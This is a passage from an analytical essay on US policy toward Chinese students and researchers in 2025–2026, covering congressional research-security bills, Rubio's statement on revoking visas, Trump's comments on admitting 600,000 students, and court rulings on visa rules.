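The case for restricting students by university depends a great deal on which list of universities is used. The Seven Sons of National Defense are universities whose main purpose is defence research. The committee says that their graduates "frequently" go on to work for the military, the intelligence services or state arms companies, though it gives no percentage. Still, it is reasonable to look harder at an aerospace engineer from Northwestern Polytechnical University, which once claimed to have produced 90% of China's drones, than at one from an ordinary university.

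The list of 58 is much less informative about any one person. It includes Peking, Tsinghua, Wuhan and Xiamen, large universities that teach everything from law to literature. SASTIND's role shows that such a university does some defence work, but a computer science undergraduate there may never have entered a defence laboratory.

The 58 universities are a small fraction of China's more than 3,000, as the committee points out, but American graduate schools mostly admit students from the top of that system. Five of the nine elite Chinese universities in the C9 League, often compared to the Ivy League, are among the 58, and a sixth, Harbin Institute of Technology, is one of the Seven Sons. A visa rule based on these lists would have kept out Moonshot AI's founder Yang Zhilin, who earned his first degree at Tsinghua. It would probably also have kept out many of the Chinese researchers who stayed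 in the United States and now work for American companies.

Some of the committee's other recommendations would do more to separate risky applicants from harmless ones. It wants Chinese nationals in sensitive STEM programmes to disclose their past research affiliations, funding and co-authored papers. It also wants the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI to review graduate visa applications in controlled fields. An applicant whose supervisor worked on missile guidance would stand out in such a review, whichever university they came from. The review would take time and staff, but it would examine each applicant's actual ties to military research.

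The committee also recommends prohibiting Chinese nationals from working in "U.S. government-supported laboratories". If that includes university laboratories with federal grants, the ban would exclude Chinese doctoral students from much of American science, including students with no link to any listed institution.

### Too much tuition or too little

In March, Moolenaar accused universities of admitting large numbers of Chinese nationals to advanced STEM programmes for financial reasons, and said elite universities had come to depend on foreign students' fees. By September, the committee was complaining that Chinese doctoral students paid almost nothing, citing the 0.2% figure from one university.

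Because the 0.2% leaves out undergraduates and master's students, both statements can be true of the same university, though not of the same students. A university that waives a doctoral student's fees is not admitting that student for the tuition. More likely, it wants the student's research and teaching. Doctoral students do the most advanced work, so the charge of greed is weakest for the students who raise the greatest security concern.

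Purdue's figures also undercut the suggestion that free tuition is a special favour to Chinese students. The university waived tuition for 81% of its 1,400 Chinese graduate students because they held staff posts, and it told the committee that it does the same for all graduate students in such posts. An American in the same job would pay no more tuition. The committee can still object to spending federal money on training people who might leave, but the strength of that objection depends on the missing stay rates.

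### From visas to research money

Moolenaar's main bill of 2025, the SAFE Research Act, would have stopped every federal research agency from funding scientists who were affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity" or had collaborators who were. He offered it as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. Researchers would have stayed ineligible for five years after ending such a connection, unless they ended it within 90 days of the law's passage, according to the American Institute of Physics.

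The bill mattered for students because it defined collaboration broadly. According to the University of Washington's *FY26 NDAA Conference Bill Is Released* (2025), the definition would have covered conferences, study abroad and work with graduate students from certain countries. A professor might therefore have put future grants at risk by taking on a Chinese doctoral student who already had a visa. AAU, which represents leading research universities, argued that institutions would in effect have had to cut all ties with many foreign universities to keep their federal funding. The House included the act in its version of the defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final text in December 2025.

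Moolenaar tried again in May 2026 with Senator Jim Banks of Indiana. Their Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries (SIRA) Act would bar federal research money from collaborations with people and organisations on existing US government blacklists. It still defines collaboration broadly, and the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer Funded Research From China* (2026) mentions co-authorship and data sharing. But universities could check names against the blacklists, which partly addresses their complaint about SAFE, and agencies could grant waivers. Moolenaar also offered SIRA as an amendment to the fiscal 2027 defence bill, according to NAICU's *House Moves National Defense Administration Act Forward*. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of that bill, while the Senate's had only got through committee, according to Cooper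 and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee have focused on the Department of Energy's national laboratories, which work on nuclear security, advanced computing and AI. Their GATE Act, introduced in March 2025, would restrict access to the laboratories for nationals of adversarial countries. In June 2026 they were still asking the Energy Secretary to act, citing about 1,900 short visits by Chinese nationals in fiscal 2025, 1,300 long-term research assignments and 2,100 jobs, according to IANS's *Senate Republicans Push to Restrict Chinese Access to US National Labs* (2026). These figures measure access and don't establish whether anyone misused it. Even so, the case for restriction is easier to make for the laboratories than for campuses, because the government owns most of the laboratories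 and some of them design nuclear weapons.

SIRA would make the contents of the government's blacklists far more important, and in October 2026 Moolenaar asked the Pentagon to expand one of them, the Section 1286 list of foreign institutions it considers a risk to American research. The Pentagon cannot fund research at any organisation that works with Chinese universities on the list, as AsiaOne's *Lawmaker calls for US research funding curbs on more Chinese schools* (2026) explains. Moolenaar wanted to add 58 universities, including Tsinghua, along with 62 laboratories and 14 institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The 58 universities appear to be the SASTIND group in *From Ph.D. to PLA*. The passages of his letter quoted in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Calls for Pentagon to Update Its List of PLA-Linked Institutions* (2026) mention AI only in general terms.

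Listing Tsinghua would not stop its graduates from getting visas. The part of the request that affects students most directly concerns the China Scholarship Council, a state body that pays for Chinese people to study abroad. According to IANS's *US Congressman asks Pentagon to widen list of PLA-linked institutions* (2026), Moolenaar wants to keep anyone the council supports out of Pentagon-funded research while that support lasts, even if the grant does not name them. This restriction is better aimed than one based on a past degree, because the council's scholarships usually require recipients to return to China afterwards. The worry about training people who will leave therefore applies to them much more than to Chinese students in general.

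The Pentagon had already ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding, according to *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026). On 19 October it announced that universities had ended more than 80 collaborations with Chinese entities after its audits. Moolenaar welcomed the result in *Moolenaar* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) and again called on Congress to pass SIRA, which would extend similar limits to every federal research agency.

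## Rubio's announcement on revoking visas and what followed

Secretary of State Marco Rubio could act without Congress, and on 28 May 2025, while Moore's bill was in committee, he issued a two-sentence statement on Chinese student visas. National Law Review's *State Department Issues ‘Put America First, Not China’ Visa Statement* (2025) reprints it in full. Rubio said his department would work with DHS to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with connections to the Communist Party "or studying in critical fields". The department would also revise its criteria to scrutinize all future visa applications from mainland China and Hong Kong more closely.

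The word "including" made the first sentence very broad, because it turned the two groups into examples. A senior administration official confirmed that the order applied to all students from China, according to Axios' *U.S. to begin revoking visas for Chinese students*. The second sentence was broader still. Brown Immigration Law's *Heightened Scrutiny of Chinese Visa Applicants* (2025) points out that it extends beyond students, so it would also affect engineers seeking work visas.

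### What Rubio left undefined

Rubio did not say which fields were critical. NPR's reporter guessed that he meant areas like semiconductor engineering and aerospace (Michigan Public, 2025). Rubio also did not say what counted as a connection to the Communist Party, which has about 100 million members. It could mean being a member, having a parent who is one, or having studied at a university with a Party committee, which all public universities in China have. Gallagher's later proposal to refuse visas to Party members and their children was clearer about whom it covered.

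State Department spokesperson Tammy Bruce declined to give examples of the fields when asked the next day, Ambrose (2025) reported in *US to ‘Aggressively Revoke’ Visas Held by Chinese Students*. Boston University warned its students in *US DOS Announces Additional Vetting of Visas for Chinese Students* (2025) that the department had issued no guidance on how it would act or what criteria it would use. Keeping such criteria secret can be justified, since an applicant who knew them could describe a missile guidance project as applied mathematics. But the secrecy also meant that students already in the country could not tell whether they were at risk, and that outsiders could not later judge whether the policy had worked.

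The statement cites no law, but Rubio had little need for a new one. The Immigration and Nationality Act lets the Secretary of State or a consular officer revoke a visa at any time, at their discretion. Section 212(a)(3)(C) of the act also lets the Secretary bar people whose entry he reasonably believes could have serious foreign policy consequences. Rubio used that section in July 2026 for a different policy against people he linked to far-left terrorism, according to JURIST's *Marco Rubio announces visa restriction policy targeting members of ‘far-left terrorist’ groups* (2026).

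A visa lets a foreign student travel to the border and ask to come in, while a separate legal status lets the student stay and study. The government can treat a revoked visa as grounds for deportation, but it has to bring a case. Earlier in May, a federal judge in San Francisco had blocked the administration from ending foreign students' legal status, as Cole reported in *Federal judge blocks Trump administration from ending legal status for foreign students*. A Chinese student who lost a visa might therefore have been able to finish a degree, but not to go home for the summer and return.

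### Who brought in DeepSeek

Rubio mentioned neither DeepSeek nor AI. Bruce said the administration would not tolerate the theft of American research and technology to build up China's military, and a State Department official told Axios that many Chinese students had come "to steal our intellectual property on Beijing's behalf". Neither Bruce nor the official named AI, though both descriptions easily cover it.

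Other people had already linked DeepSeek to Chinese students in the United States. Grassley did so in his March speech, and Johnston and Zegart did so in their April study of where DeepSeek's staff had trained. Gallagher's article about Chinese students and the AI race came out in August, after the announcement.

Rubio was worried about Chinese students long before DeepSeek. In 2018, as a senator, he asked the FBI director about the risk they posed, especially those in advanced science and mathematics programmes. Ambrose also recalls that Rubio wanted to restrict Chinese citizens at all 17 of the Energy Department's national laboratories, when Congress had agreed to do so at only three. DeepSeek may have made it easier to win support for the announcement, but Rubio would probably have backed something like it anyway.

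Trade negotiations between the United States and China may also explain the timing. The senior official who spoke to Axios linked the two, saying, "Everything is connected." If student visas were a bargaining chip from the start, the administration might be expected to trade them away.

### Beijing, the universities and the question of coercion

The Chinese embassy in Washington formally protested and told the United States to correct its mistakes at once. Democrats disagreed more about the aim than about the method. Seth Moulton, who sits on the House Select Committee, told NOTUS that real risks in STEM fields demanded "targeted action", but that a ban would throw away America's ability to attract the best people. Fedasiuk, the former State Department adviser, said that strategists in Beijing were "actually excited" because they expected restrictions to help China in the long run. Civil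 rights lawyers at the Asian Law Caucus objected in *Trump’s New Assault on Chinese Students and Scholars Betrays Americans’ Core Values* that students would not be told the grounds against them or given a chance to respond.

Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had argued that every Chinese student is an agent of the Communist Party "whether they like it or not", because officials debrief those who go home and can punish the families of those who don't. Maria Zuber, a professor at MIT, had told Congress that spring that such coercion was possible in theory, but that she knew of no evidence that the United States had lost any significant scientific information through it.

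Beijing does put pressure on students through their families. NOTUS describes a student who told the House Select Committee in 2023 that security officials had visited his parents in China after he created a Facebook page for a vigil for victims of the 1989 massacre of pro-democracy protesters. The officials wanted the page taken down. This supports Risch's claim about the method, but his argument depends on cases where officials used it to obtain research, not to silence a student. Zuber's answer isn't conclusive either, because a student who had handed over data under threat would have good reason to hide it.

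Zuber's point about how many students go home was better supported. According to a National Science Foundation study she cited, about 80% of Chinese students with American STEM doctorates were still in the United States ten years later, so the debriefings Risch described would miss most of them. She also did not oppose all limits. MIT does not accept postdoctoral researchers from the Seven Sons of National Defense, roughly the kind of screening Moulton wanted the government to do.

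### How many visas the State Department revoked

Nobody seems to have published a count of the Chinese students who lost their visas under the May statement. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOS announces visa revocations for Chinese students* lists only Rubio's press release, with no later order or guidance. In 2020, by contrast, the State Department gave a figure for revocations under Proclamation 10043 within about three months.

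The figure usually quoted is over 6,000 student visas revoked by August 2025, across all nationalities. Kirchner and Schorr (2026), in *America's Student Visa Program Should Not Give China a Pass*, attribute more than 4,000 of those revocations to crime and several hundred to support for terrorism, which leaves somewhat under 2,000 for every other reason. Even if all of those had been Chinese students whom Rubio's department selected for their field or their Party ties, they would have been less than 1% of the roughly 277,000 Chinese students then in the country. The true number is probably much smaller. Kirchner and Schorr wrote for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, and they praise Rubio's announcement at some length, so they would surely have cited a large number of Chinese revocations if they had known of one.

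The promise of closer scrutiny may have mattered more. *Student Visas From China and India Cut in Half Under Trump* (LaChance, 2026) reports that student visas issued to Chinese nationals fell 34%, from 61,075 in 2024 to 40,034. But visas for Indians also fell steeply, and Rubio's statement did not apply to them, so some of the causes must have been more general. The day before the announcement, Rubio had ordered a halt to student visa interviews, and he then expanded social media vetting for applicants from every country. Kirchner and Schorr say that this vetting looks for hostility to the United States, support for terrorism and antisemitic harassment, so it would not catch a machine learning student who was headed for a Chinese defence laboratory but posted nothing of that kind.

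Some Chinese students also stopped wanting to study in the United States. The Standard's *Bucking base Trump defends Chinese students in US* lists perceived hostility in America among the reasons for falling numbers, along with a weaker Chinese economy and better Chinese universities. None of these reasons applies especially to people with military ties. The applicants who give up first may well be those with the best offers elsewhere.

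### Trump's 600,000

Two weeks after Rubio's statement, President Trump announced a framework for a trade deal with China under which Chinese students would keep coming, something he said "has always been good with me!" Asked the next day about security, he agreed that "you have to watch students", but said the same was true of other people, and that he favoured letting students stay after their degrees. The Federalist's *Trump Is Wrong. America Shouldn’t Be Admitting Chinese Nationals To Its Universities* countered with a 2019 FBI report on China's use of "non-traditional collectors" of intellectual property. The FBI wrote that these were mostly postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors, some of them unaware of their role, but that the vast majority of Chinese students and researchers were in the country for legitimate reasons. The report is a decent argument for vetting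 doctoral students in STEM fields, but doesn't do much to justify turning away other Chinese students.

On 25 August, answering questions about the trade talks, Trump said it was "very important" to admit as many as 600,000 Chinese students. Without them, he said, the college system "would go to hell very quickly", starting with the colleges that were already struggling. The White House then said that the number "references two years worth of visas" and continued existing policy. Two years of visas at the 2024 rate would come to far fewer than 600,000. Doubling the 277,000 students enrolled would come closer.

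Many restrictionists treated the number as a concession that Trump could withdraw. The Washington Examiner's *Conservatives renew push to reverse Chinese student visas* quotes Representative Mark Harris, who wanted "guardrails" before any deal, and Ian Oxnevad of the National Association of Scholars, who said a deal would hand scientific expertise to Beijing. But Trump had set no quota, so there was little to withdraw, and no president can fill places that universities have not offered or students have not applied for. Enrolment kept falling, to about 254,000 in 2025–26.

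In *Revoke Chinese student visas, don't double them*, the newspaper's editorial board suspected that Trump was using his wide powers over visas to get a better trade deal, and said that national security should not be traded in this way. The objection holds because a student who is too dangerous to admit in May is still too dangerous in June, whatever China offers on trade. And if the administration was willing to trade the restrictions away within two weeks, it is hard to believe that it thought most of these students were dangerous. The editorial also claims, without offering evidence, that the Communist Party has screened and indoctrinated every one of them.

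### The case for a numerical limit

In the America First Policy Institute's January 2026 article, Kirchner and Schorr answer Trump's economic argument more directly than the others do. They accept that some universities might close without Chinese students and say this would be good. In their view, weak colleges sell degrees of little value and leave young Americans in debt, so a college that depends on foreign fees should change its business model or shut. They want strict vetting and a cap on the number of foreign students, which American law has never set.

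The article does not propose a numerical limit. The nearest thing to one is the administration's request that Harvard and other elite colleges limit foreign students to 15% of enrolment and students from any single country to 5%. Kirchner and Schorr argue that without limits, foreign students take places, research grants and teaching posts from Americans. They also say that Chinese enrolment grew by 340% between 2000 and 2025, a figure that obscures the decline over the last five of those years.

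On security, the article cites Yanqing Ye, whom prosecutors charged in 2020 with hiding her links to the Chinese military while she did research at Boston University. It also cites Ji Chaoqun, an electrical engineering student in Illinois whom a jury convicted in 2022 of acting as a Chinese agent. Ye's case is close to what the House Select Committee fears, but a cap would be a poor way to prevent another. It limits how many students come regardless of who they are, and someone with orders from the army could take one of the remaining places as easily as anyone else. The article also asks for vetting, which does fit its examples.

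Trump and his critics were also talking about different students. Trump's argument concerns students who pay full fees, often undergraduates and master's students, at colleges that need the money. The security argument is mostly about doctoral students at leading research universities, who pay little or nothing. The government could keep admitting the first group and screen the second much more closely without contradicting either argument. Proclamation 10043 already does a little of this by exempting undergraduates.

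### From the Beijing summit to the end of 2026

Trump defended Chinese students again during his visit to Beijing in May 2026, this time admitting that part of his base disagreed. According to The Standard, he told the Fox News host Sean Hannity that turning away China's students would be "very insulting". He put their number at half a million, nearly twice the real one, as Annahar's *Trump wraps up China visit and holds private meeting* shows. He also predicted, according to Fox News, that if America refused them, China would "start building universities". This prediction is a cruder form of the argument Allen and Wong Leung made against Gallagher, and it is out of date, since most of DeepSeek's researchers had trained at universities that China built long ago. The same Fox News report quotes Representative Gabe Vasquez, a Democrat from New Mexico, who did mention AI, listing it among the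 fields where the country needs foreign graduates to stay.

Two months later, in a televised address on 16 July, Trump accused China of stealing 220 million American voter files as part of a campaign to influence elections. Beijing called the accusation a fabrication. Heinrichs (2026), in *If China targeted our elections, why reward it with 600,000 student visas?*, called for a large, immediate cut in Chinese student visas. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wrote to Rubio asking him to cancel all such visas and issue no more until the government had fully accounted for the "infiltration" and reviewed its vetting. Prokerala's *US Congresswoman seeks revocation of Chinese student visas* quotes her letter at length.

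Luna called this a proportionate response, but Trump had described hackers stealing data. In her letter, she calls universities vulnerable and the visa system a "potential vector" for Chinese influence, but she does not say that any student helped take the files. Heinrichs at least had a separate reason, the opportunities for espionage in university research, but the speech did not strengthen it. The State Department has not announced a mass cancellation of visas.

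On the day of the speech, DHS announced its four-year limit on student stays. The department said it was closing a "loophole" that let foreigners remain indefinitely without routine checks (Quaggin, 2026, *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students*). The rule applied to students of every nationality and would also have barred graduate students from changing universities or academic goals (Milliken, 2026, *Policy primer*). It would appeal to restrictionists because officials would have had to review many doctoral students again around their fourth year, when the students know most about their laboratory's work.

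The rule never took effect. Judge F. Dennis Saylor struck it down on 16 November 2026, finding that DHS had not properly considered the less burdensome option of enforcing the rules through the database it already uses to track foreign students. He also held that the limits on changing course or university exceeded the department's legal powers. The government can still appeal, according to NAFSA (2026), an association of international educators that was one of the plaintiffs. Unless an appeal succeeds, the old open-ended system stays in place.

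Relations between the two presidents had recovered enough for Xi Jinping to make a state visit to Washington in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a new dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but nothing about Chinese students' visas. Xi did say that China would welcome 100,000 American students for exchanges (Pak, 2026, *Xi said China would welcome American students for exchanges. What's the reality?*). If Americans took up the offer, it would weaken the complaint that so few of them study in China. It would also complicate the House Select Committee's demand for reciprocity, because someone would have to decide whether an American's short exchange counts the same as a Chinese student's six-year doctorate.
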